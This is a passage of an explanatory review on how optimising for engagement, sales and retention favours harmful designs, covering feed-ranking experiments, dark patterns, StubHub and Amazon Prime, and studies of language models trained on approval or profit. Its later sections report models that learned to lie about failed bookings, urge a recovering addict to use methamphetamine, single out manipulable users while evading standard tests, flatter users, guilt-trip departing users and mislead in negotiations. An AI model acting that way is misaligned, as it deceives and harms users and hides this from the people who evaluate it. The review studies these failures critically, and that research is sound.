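Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the team keeps p at 0.2 and makes the content interesting for longer, by raising q to about 0.886, the session again averages 9 items but the utility is 8.5. The team can't distinguish this feed from the compelling one by average session length, but it might be able to with a survey. As sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if p is greater than q and eventually rises if q is greater. Platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, but they may need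 only enough to tell which kind of content they have.

Engagement is a good proxy in this model if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose p never exceeds a, and v is always within b of some typical value v_0. Then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2bT + a(v_0 + b)/(1 − a)

where T is the session length in the feed that would be best for the user. With a and b both at 0.05, v_0 = 2 and T = 5, the loss is at most 0.6 out of a utility of around 5. The condition on value matters because a platform can lengthen sessions without any compulsion, for example by offering a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

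Users in Besbes and colleagues' model miss out on niche items, and the platform can't detect this loss from their engagement with popular ones. This model doesn't involve compulsion either. In both models, the feed serves users poorly because it optimises what the platform can observe.

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the failure in their model arises because engagement is a poor measure of happiness. A platform that sells advertising also has a financial reason to put engagement ahead of happiness, since it earns money from the extra items in a 9-item session. The assumption that users know how a visit will turn out, and stay away if it isn't worth it, may also be too optimistic. The model leaves out habits, although past use can change what a person wants.

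### How creators respond

So far the feed has only chosen among a fixed set of posts. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) adds creators who compete for recommendations. Each creator makes one item and decides how much quality and how many tricks to put into it. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users like quality and dislike tricks, and they refuse an item if they would rather do something else. The platform recommends the most engaging item that the user would accept.

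Suppose that all users are the same, and that an item made with no effort is still worth 1 to them. If the platform recommended items at random, creators would gain nothing from effort, so they would add no tricks and every user would get 1. When the platform ranks by engagement, creators add tricks until users are barely willing to watch. To add more tricks, a creator then has to add quality to make up for them. Users end up with less than the 1 they would get from random recommendations, and with nothing if adding tricks takes no effort.

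The result holds only if that starting value is positive and users are identical. If some users tolerate tricks better than others, ranking for engagement can leave users better or worse off than random recommendations would. An item made for the less tolerant group has to offer more quality to make up for its tricks. When the platform shows that item to a more tolerant user, the user keeps some of the benefit, which may be more than random recommendations would have provided.

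Because creators use quality to make up for tricks, better items also tend to contain more tricks. Immorlica and colleagues found this correlation in Milli and colleagues' Twitter data. Making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people watch, since creators then have fewer tricks to make up for. Immorlica and colleagues also show that, once creators have adjusted, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. However, a platform couldn't simply switch to ranking by quality, because it often can't observe quality directly.

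### Ranked feeds against chronological ones

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking in February 2023 with 806 American users. For each person, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. This design controls for whom people follow, which many earlier studies did not do.

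The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (0.2 usually counts as a small difference and 0.5 as medium). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24. Readers felt angrier, by 0.27, and felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. The researchers had expected the ranking to make people feel better, because Twitter tested whether it kept users coming back. It raised happiness slightly, but also raised anger, sadness and anxiety.

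Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06, but rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranking increased use even though it chose political tweets that people wanted less.

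Milli and colleagues next built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it dropped tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore make their feeds more agreeable but also more one-sided. The feed could only draw on about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking. A platform choosing from all available posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

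The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets in a survey instead of scrolling past them. A later experiment avoided the second problem. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues built feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to different feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party.

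The Bluesky experiment lasted only two months, and Bluesky's users lean left, but its agreement with the Twitter experiment matters because Brady and colleagues wrote the algorithm themselves. They knew it was ranking for engagement, whereas nobody outside Twitter could be sure what else influenced Twitter's ranking.

### Does toxic content pay?

A platform loses money by removing angry posts if those posts keep people on the site. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether toxic content has this effect, using a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments from a random group of users on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) defines toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile. People who saw less of it spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. In a separate survey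 experiment, the researchers found signs that toxic posts arouse curiosity and that content can draw people in without making them better off.

This is direct evidence of an incentive gap, since the platforms earn money from advertisements. In the Bluesky experiment, however, the engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, and users of a feed designed to reduce the influence of extreme accounts said after the election that they enjoyed Bluesky more. The two experiments measured different things, and a person can scroll for longer without liking or posting more. Even so, the Bluesky result suggests that a platform can sometimes reduce outrage without losing much activity.

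### Do ranked feeds change what people think?

The best-known evidence on the other side is an experiment from the 2020 US election, published in 2023. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds of a random group of users with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarisation. A companion experiment removed reshared posts, which reduced the political news users saw but had no detectable effect on their beliefs. Studies of YouTube have also found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, rather than being led there step by step by its recommendations, as many people had supposed.

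Guess and colleagues also found that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than the ranked one. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* disputes how far that finding applies. Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the ranked feed contained less misinformation than usual for part of the experiment. This objection weakens the finding about misinformation more than the one about attitudes.

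*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the lack of change in attitudes. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. When these people switched to the ranked feed, their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. The political views of people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change.

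The difference may come from the accounts people followed. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and people who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts. An experiment that only switches ranking off, like the one on Facebook and Instagram, would miss an effect that had already happened. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not observe.

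It is also unclear how much of the shift is due to ranking for engagement. X's ranking did favour engaging posts, with those in the ranked feed averaging 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. But it also raised the share of conservative posts by 20% and of liberal posts by only 3%, and cut posts from news organisations by 58%. These changes may partly reflect what people click on and partly other choices by the company, since Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences.

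Neither switch had a significant effect on polarisation or life satisfaction. The evidence that ranking makes people unhappy is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it fills feeds with angry posts, and claims about compulsive use or teenagers' mental health need separate support. Milli and colleagues did measure anger, but only straight after each tweet, and the reaction may not have lasted.

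These experiments also don't measure how ranking changes what creators post, because they change the feed for a few thousand people while creators go on writing for the ranked feeds that most people use. On X, for example, 76% of the participants were using the ranked feed at the start. If creators have learned to write angrier posts because ranking rewards them, those posts appear in the chronological feed too, and comparing the two feeds understates the effect of ranking. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, and it applies equally to the 2020 experiments. Peretti's email and Immorlica and colleagues' model both suggest that creators do respond this way, but neither gives the size of the effect.

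## How do sales and retention tests select harmful product features?

Companies use ranking to choose which posts people see, and A/B tests to choose other parts of the product, including prices, buttons and cancellation pages. Beale and colleagues left open whether harmful options score higher than honest ones, but companies and researchers have measured this directly for sales pages.

In a hypothetical two-week test, a streaming service shows each of two sign-up pages to 1,000 visitors. The clear page brings in 100 subscriptions, 5 of them from people who misread it. The other page prints the price in pale grey and brings in 110 subscriptions, 20 of them by mistake. The second page brings in fewer intentional subscriptions, 90 instead of 95, but the test counts all subscriptions and shows a 10% gain. Most of the 20 people who subscribed by mistake will notice the charge only after the test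 has ended.

The company adopts the grey page. If a designer later proposes going back to dark print, the test will show a 9% loss, and the designer will have to explain why the company should accept it. Winning changes, including confusing ones, therefore build up in the product and are hard to remove.

A longer test might help. Suppose the company counts only subscribers who are still paying after six months, and everyone who meant to subscribe stays. The grey page then wins only if more than a third of the accidental subscribers stay too. That share depends partly on how hard it is to cancel, so a confusing cancellation page makes a confusing sign-up page more profitable.

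### StubHub's hidden fees

StubHub, a website where people resell event tickets, ran one of the clearest tests of this kind. Since January 2014 it had shown buyers the full price from the start. In August 2015 it began showing half of its American visitors prices that left out its fee of about 15% until the checkout page. The experiment lasted ten days and included several million users.

Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) report in *Price Salience and Product Choice* that hiding the fee raised revenue per user by almost 21%. Users who saw the fee late were 14% more likely to buy, and those who bought spent about 5% more because they chose better seats. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to these more expensive choices.

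Hiding a fee until checkout leads people to overspend because they choose a ticket before seeing its full price. A buyer with a budget of $100 might pick a ticket listed at $100, then find at checkout that it costs $115. Staying within budget would mean going back to find a ticket listed at about $87, but fewer than a quarter of the users with hidden fees went back to look again. Many others gave up at checkout, but hiding the fee had brought so many more people to checkout that sales still rose.

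A longer test would probably not have changed the result. Over the next twelve months, buyers in the hidden-fee group were 3.3% less likely to stop using StubHub than buyers who had seen full prices. Blake and colleagues are cautious about this figure because the two groups may differ. Among people who had logged in before the experiment, the difference was not significant. Experience with the site gave users only limited protection, as hiding the fee still raised revenue by 15% among those with at least ten earlier visits.

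On 1 September, StubHub began hiding its fees from everyone. People who had encountered hidden fees during the experiment then spent as much as people encountering them for the first time, which suggests they had not learned to allow for them. Unlike Facebook's clickbait, the hidden fees do not appear to have hurt the company, so the problem was an incentive gap.

A company can act against a test result, at least for a while. In an earlier test in 2012, people were about an eighth less likely to buy tickets for football matches when fees were shown upfront (a result just short of the usual standard of significance), yet StubHub adopted upfront fees in 2014. Hiding charges also does not always increase sales. Blake and colleagues describe an experiment at a German cinema chain, which hid the surcharge for 3D films from some of its 34,000 online customers until checkout. More people began a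 purchase but more also abandoned one, and the two effects cancelled out, so a test on sales would have given the chain no reason to hide the surcharge.

### Mild and aggressive deception

Hidden fees are one kind of deceptive design, or dark pattern, which gets users to do things they would not choose to do if the interface were clear. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested how well several dark patterns work on large samples of American adults.

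In the first experiment, participants answered questions about privacy. The researchers then told them, falsely, that they had been signed up for a data protection plan that would charge a monthly fee after a free trial. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild deceptive design that offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and people who chose the latter had to state that they did not wish to protect their data. In the aggressive version, those who still refused had to get through up to three more screens with countdown timers and then a confusing final question. Strahilevitz (2022) gives the results in a presentation for California's privacy regulator.

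| Version | Accepted | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals | Expressed anger | Left the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% | 5.7% | – |
| Mild | 26% | 25% | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% | 12.8% | 11.1% |

A company that measured only acceptances would choose the aggressive version. If it also tracked how many people complained or left, it might reject that version, but it would have little reason to reject the mild one, which more than doubled acceptances without making people noticeably angrier. Complaints are also a poor guide because the bad mood in the aggressive group came entirely from people who had refused the plan, while those who had accepted it were no unhappier than anyone else.

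A second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested individual tactics. Putting the price in small grey print, or claiming that only three trial memberships were left, improved people's mood compared with a neutral offer. The researchers also asked half of the participants, "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third answered yes, which counted as accepting, but only half of those people knew that they had accepted, and a sales dashboard would not distinguish them from the rest.

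The researchers also varied the monthly price, but acceptance did not differ significantly between $8.99 (19.8%) and $38.99 (17.3%). The tactics had a larger effect on less educated people, which an average acceptance rate does not show. Among people with no more than a high school education, acceptance rose from 7.2% with the neutral offer to 17.8% with a deceptive one, while among graduates it rose from 17.8% to 22%.

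Nobody in these experiments paid, and almost three-quarters of participants in the second said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month. Strahilevitz suspects that far fewer would have cancelled. StubHub's experiment is better evidence about real spending, but Luguri and Strahilevitz could ask people what they thought they had agreed to, which a company's sales figures rarely include.

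### Amazon Prime

Court documents about Amazon Prime, a subscription for free delivery and video, show what can happen when a company learns that people are subscribing by mistake. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023 and later added three executives as defendants.

The FTC objected to how Amazon enrolled Prime subscribers and how it handled cancellations. Shoppers saw at least one offer to join Prime, and often several, before they could pay for an order. The offers had a prominent button to enrol and an inconspicuous link to decline. Joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling took six, across four pages with fifteen options, according to the FTC's account in GALA's *A Prime Example of Dark Patterns*. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about a long and arduous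 war. Company policy was to send customers who telephoned to the same web pages, even though the staff who answered could have cancelled the subscription themselves.

Amazon had clearer designs available. The FTC's original complaint alleged that Amazon's leaders "slowed, avoided, and even undid" changes that they knew would reduce unintended enrolment, because the changes would also hurt the company's finances. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) makes a similar allegation about proposals to simplify Iliad. The streaming service's designer faced the same problem, because a clearer page gets fewer sign-ups and the metric counts the drop as a loss even when the missing sign-ups would have been accidental.

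If the FTC's account is right, ignorance can't explain the delay, because people decided to keep a confusing page after employees had explained what it did. According to the FTC, employees began raising the problem with company leaders as early as 2016, and an internal newsletter described accidental sign-ups as "well documented". TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case* reports that other internal comments called subscription selling "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

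Amazon disputed this account. In 2023 it told PYMNTS that it had always made it "clear and simple" to join and cancel Prime. The FTC said Amazon had substantially changed the cancellation process for at least some subscribers shortly before the lawsuit, under pressure from the agency. According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), the trial began on 22 September 2025, after the judge had rejected several of Amazon's defences, and the two sides settled on its fourth day. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling as easy as joining. Two executives paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years.

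Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Willkie (2025). Smith (2025) reports in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* that Amazon maintained that it and its executives had always followed the law. Amazon also said that the required pages largely matched those it already used. The case ended without a jury's verdict on the disputed facts, and the quotations come from documents that the FTC selected. The quotations are stronger evidence that employees knew about accidental sign-ups than of why each executive acted as they did.

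The settlement comes to about $71 for each of the roughly 35 million customers affected, or a little under five months of Prime at $14.99 a month. This is C in Beale and colleagues' equation, the penalty that the apparent return leaves out, and it came nine years after the first warnings the FTC cites. Whether the practice was profitable despite the settlement depends on how long unwilling subscribers kept paying.

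### Features that are hard to stop using

Companies also test for retention, meaning whether people stay or come back. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, endless scroll removes the bottom of the page, and notifications bring people back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, autoplay and endless scroll would raise p, the chance that a user continues without considering whether to stop. All three features can be convenient, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra use people want.

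In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment on about 2,000 American adults' use of six major platforms, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They paid some participants to use social media less temporarily. These people kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that using social media now makes a person more likely to use it later. The researchers also let some participants limit their own future screen time, and this substantially reduced their use. Choosing to set a limit suggests that a participant expected to use social media more than they wanted to without one.

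Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to calculate how much people would use social media if they had no self-control problems. They attributed 31% of use to these problems, which would be about 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours a day on social media. In a policy brief four years later, Allcott and colleagues still put the share at about a third.

The experiment measured the reductions in use directly, but the 31% depends on the model's assumptions, including those about how well people foresee their own behaviour. The experiment also did not vary autoplay or endless scroll, so it can't show how much of the 31% comes from either feature. The estimate covers time that people would rather have spent differently, not harm to their health.

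A longer test can expose clickbait, but it makes a habit-forming feature look even better. If a feature keeps people watching ten minutes longer this week and that makes them more likely to return next month, a longer test will show a larger gain.

### Is it addiction, and does it harm teenagers?

Economists use "addiction" more loosely than clinicians, who normally diagnose it only when there is serious impairment. Allcott and colleagues mean a combination of habit and imperfect self-control, which could describe someone who watches half an hour more than they planned and is otherwise fine.

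Psychologists disagree about whether any social media use meets the clinical standard for addiction. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, describes both positions in a passage quoted in *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), a Techdirt opinion piece critical of recent verdicts against Meta and YouTube. Some researchers point to compulsive users who lose control, have symptoms resembling withdrawal and continue despite the harm. Others reply that the evidence for neurological dependency is weak, that studies rely on self-reports, and that many heavy users show no real impairment unless they had earlier problems. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a few people but not for the vast majority. Her view is compatible with the 31% estimate, because most people could have mild trouble stopping while only a few are seriously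 impaired.

Whether social media harms adolescents is a separate question, since it could harm even those who use it in moderation. Some of the best causal evidence of harm comes from slightly older users. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006. They found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, and suggested that unfavourable comparisons with other students were a likely reason. Facebook was then a much simpler product than today's feeds, so the result is evidence about social media but not about autoplay or recommendation algorithms.

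In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. A US National Academies committee reviewed the research a few years later and concluded that it did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. However, surveys like these can't establish cause, and a small average association can hide severe harm to a few adolescents.

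Retention tests have the same weakness. If a new feature adds 50 minutes a day for the 2% of users who struggle most to stop, and nothing for anyone else, average use rises by one minute. On a large platform, that would look like a modest success. The company could check which users the extra minute came from without settling the argument about addiction.

### Selection without software

Food companies selected products by sales long before A/B testing. From 1980 to 2001, American tobacco companies owned several of the country's leading food companies. *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system* (Fazzino, Jun and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether tobacco-owned food companies sold more "hyper-palatable" foods. These foods combine fat with sodium, fat with sugar, or carbohydrates with sodium in amounts that can make them hard to stop eating.

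Between 1988 and 2001, foods from tobacco-owned companies were 29% more likely than other foods to be hyper-palatable because of their fat and sodium content, and 80% more likely because of their carbohydrate and sodium content. By 2018 the difference had disappeared because such foods were widespread. More than 57% of available foods met the fat-and-sodium definition, whether or not a tobacco company had once owned the brand.

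This pattern fits a market in which successful recipes spread to competitors, but it doesn't prove that this happened. Tobacco companies may have bought food businesses that already specialised in salty, fatty products, and consumers may simply have wanted more of them. Fazzino herself says in *Tobacco companies pushed addictive hyperpalatable foods into US markets* that the data cannot establish the companies' intentions. The study also doesn't measure anyone's health. Ludwig (2026), in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, argues that obesity research should concentrate on how foods affect metabolism, not on how tempting they are. The study is useful here mainly as a reminder that selling whatever people buy most of can produce such a pattern without an algorithm.

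### Deceptive pages that nobody asked for

Language models increasingly propose the versions that a test compares. Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, asked 20 people to build pages for an imaginary online shop with ChatGPT. Without mentioning deception, the participants then asked for changes that would serve a business goal, such as making a sale more likely. All 20 websites ended up with at least one deceptive design, and ChatGPT gave no warning about any of them. Only four participants expressed concern about the result.

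The problem extends beyond ChatGPT. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four language models generate common parts of shopping websites, and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the parts. The most common were colours that steered people towards one choice and layouts that hid essential information. Deceptive designs became more common when prompts stressed business interests, such as increasing sales. Prompts that stressed values reduced them the most.

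No sales test had selected these pages. The models had probably learned these designs from existing websites, many of which companies had already tuned for sales. If so, designs that won old tests are now among the starting options for new ones, and a shop that has never run a test can end up using them.

The chance that a test picks a deceptive page depends on how many of the proposed versions are deceptive. Suppose testing doubles the odds that the winner is deceptive, compared with choosing at random. If 5% of the proposed versions are deceptive, the winner will be deceptive about 10% of the time. If 55.8% are, as with Chen and colleagues' components, the figure is 72%.

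## What do language models do when rewarded for approval, engagement or profit?

ChatGPT produced deceptive shop pages even though nobody had trained it on the shop's sales. A company can push a language model further towards a commercial goal by training it on a signal such as ratings, clicks or purchases, as Meta did with AdLlama, or by instructing it to pursue profit. Training has lasting effects because it changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, whereas the company can delete an instruction at any time. A model might respond badly to one method but not the other, so each needs its own evidence.

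### Training on approval

Many chatbots show a thumbs-up button under each answer, which gives the company an easy-to-collect proxy objective for helpfulness. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns when its reward is the user's rating. They simulated several uses of a chatbot, including therapy-style conversations and a booking service, with other language models playing the users and rating the replies. They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones.

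The model learned to get good ratings through manipulation and deception. As a booking assistant, it claimed bookings had gone through when they had failed. As a therapist, it encouraged harmful habits and told one recovering addict to take a small hit of methamphetamine to get through the week. In another version of the experiment, only 2% of users would reward manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly. Its average behaviour therefore looked almost normal, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly missed the change.

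Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users and made some of them reward manipulation. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to find such users during training, but not how common they are among real people.

Real people do seem to reward a milder fault called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that replies from 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot, sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were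 more willing to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would therefore reward sycophancy. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering.

Anthropic has looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for ones that could disempower users by leading them to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of false beliefs, appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300. But users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to others.

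Approval fell below the usual level when users showed signs of having acted on a conversation and regretted it, such as people who sent messages Claude had drafted and then wrote that they wished they hadn't. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversations favourably. Waiting longer before asking for a rating would therefore catch only some of the harm. These figures are correlations and come only from users who chose to give a rating. However, those users were real customers, whereas Williams and colleagues used simulated ones.

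Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, depend on engagement more directly. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 1,200 farewells from six popular apps. In about two-fifths of them, the chatbot responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with American adults, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between session length and value. The more coercive replies also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that measured only session length would overestimate the tactic's worth.

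The farewell study doesn't show why the chatbots used the tactic. Their developers may have trained them on engagement, instructed them to use it in a prompt, or used a model that had learned clingy dialogue from fiction. One of the six apps, a wellness service called Flourish, never used such tactics, so a companion chatbot doesn't have to behave this way.

### Training on sales, votes and likes

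*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on commercial training. The title is El and Zou's name for competitive success that comes with less safe and less honest behaviour. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign speeches from the biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They prompted the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

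In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each customer chose one of the two pitches. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the winning pitch and discards the other. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the customers' comments on both pitches. The election and social media tasks worked the same way, with votes and likes in place of purchases.

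For the test, the trained and untrained versions of a model each wrote a pitch for the same new product, and the simulated customers had to buy from one of them. A 50% win rate would mean that training made no difference. Llama won 56.3% of the time after rejection fine-tuning, and El and Zou report the extra 6.3 points as an increase in sales. But total sales were fixed, because every customer had to buy. The figure measures how many customers a seller would take from an identical rival that had not trained its model.

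A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of texts it flagged, averaged over three passes.

| Harmful content | Qwen: untrained | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: untrained | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
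| Populist language in speeches | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Nearly every measure of harmful behaviour rose after training, with one large exception: disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell by more than a quarter. In Qwen's posts it almost tripled. If the untrained model's output is treated as random choice, training with text feedback gives an unethical odds ratio of about 3.0 for disinformation in Qwen's posts, 1.1 for misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches and 0.7 for disinformation in Llama's posts.

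Some of the increases are too small to mean much. Llama's rise in misrepresentation, from 2.28% to 2.60%, is about three more pitches in a thousand. On two of GPT-4o's three passes, the untrained and trained versions had the same rate, 2.54%, and the whole rise comes from the third, in which the untrained version had a lower rate. Qwen's rise in disinformation is much more reliable, because in every pass the untrained model was below 1.8% and the model trained with text feedback was above 4.6%.

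The checks also measured less than their labels imply. GPT-4o flagged "disinformation" if a text contained a number or quantitative claim that was not in the source, whether or not it was true. In one post, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta as 80, when the article said at least 78. "Populism" meant charged phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people". The sales check asked whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct, which does not directly test whether the pitch misdescribed the product. The model did invent product details, though. Its pitch for a watch case mentioned no material before training, "high-quality materials" after rejection fine-tuning, and silicone after text feedback, although the product description did not mention silicone.

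Qwen's results also make it harder to blame the pursuit of sales. The model barely improved at selling, with win rates of 50.1% and 50.5%, yet its misrepresentation rose by 57% and 40%, the largest relative increases in the sales task. Fine-tuning may have increased misrepresentation regardless of what was rewarded. El and Zou compared trained models only with untrained ones. Comparing them with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would have shown how much of the change came from selecting the winning pitches.

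El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated audiences described only by traits such as age, sex, education and income. Misrepresentation rose again, by 18% on average, and populist language by 19%. Disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. Only misleading sales pitches and populist language therefore increased with both kinds of audience. The numbers for misleading pitches are tiny, and a candidate might choose to use populist language anyway.

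The study's most quoted figures are also partly mismatched. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the marketing figure comes from Llama after text feedback. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures are correctly paired. El and Zou kept all of these pairs in their abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Pairing the figures correctly makes the trade-off in sales look less steep but does not reverse it.

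### Training agents to bargain

In haggling, one side's gain is mostly the other's loss, whereas a sales pitch can succeed through better writing. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Suppose a buyer can get a bag of rice elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1.00. Any price in between benefits both, and the $1.00 gap is the surplus they divide. Both agents sent a message and a price in each of up to six rounds. In some versions, each agent knew the other's limit, and in others one or both had to guess. GPT-5.2 scored honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the other side even at one's own expense, with 2 for keeping quiet without misleading.

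Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba were misleading even without special training. When only one side knew both limits, the models in that role averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty. They seldom lied outright, but they often misled with claims that were technically true. The uninformed side still took more of the surplus, contrary to the game theory prediction that the better-informed side will take most of it. This was apparently because the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side gave way.

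Training on profit made the agents better at bargaining and less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer, as a seller or as both, with a reward equal to its share of the surplus. When the trained buyer knew the seller's limit, it moved the average price in its own favour by about 45% of the surplus. Its honesty score fell by 0.35. The trained seller moved the price in its favour by 35% to 47% of the surplus, depending on the training algorithm, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. With one of the two algorithms, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to buy elsewhere.

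When a single model learned both roles by playing against itself, prices favoured the seller, fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the surplus. In one example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the trained model makes offers beyond the other side's limit, but the messages are nearly the same bland pleasantries as before training, so someone who read only the messages would notice little.

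These results are stronger evidence that the reward had a harmful effect than the sales results are, because the trained agents gained a great deal and the change was larger for the role the researchers trained. However, they come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. People also commonly bluff about their limits when haggling, so behaviour that earns a low honesty score here would not always count as misconduct between people.

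### Telling a model to maximise profit

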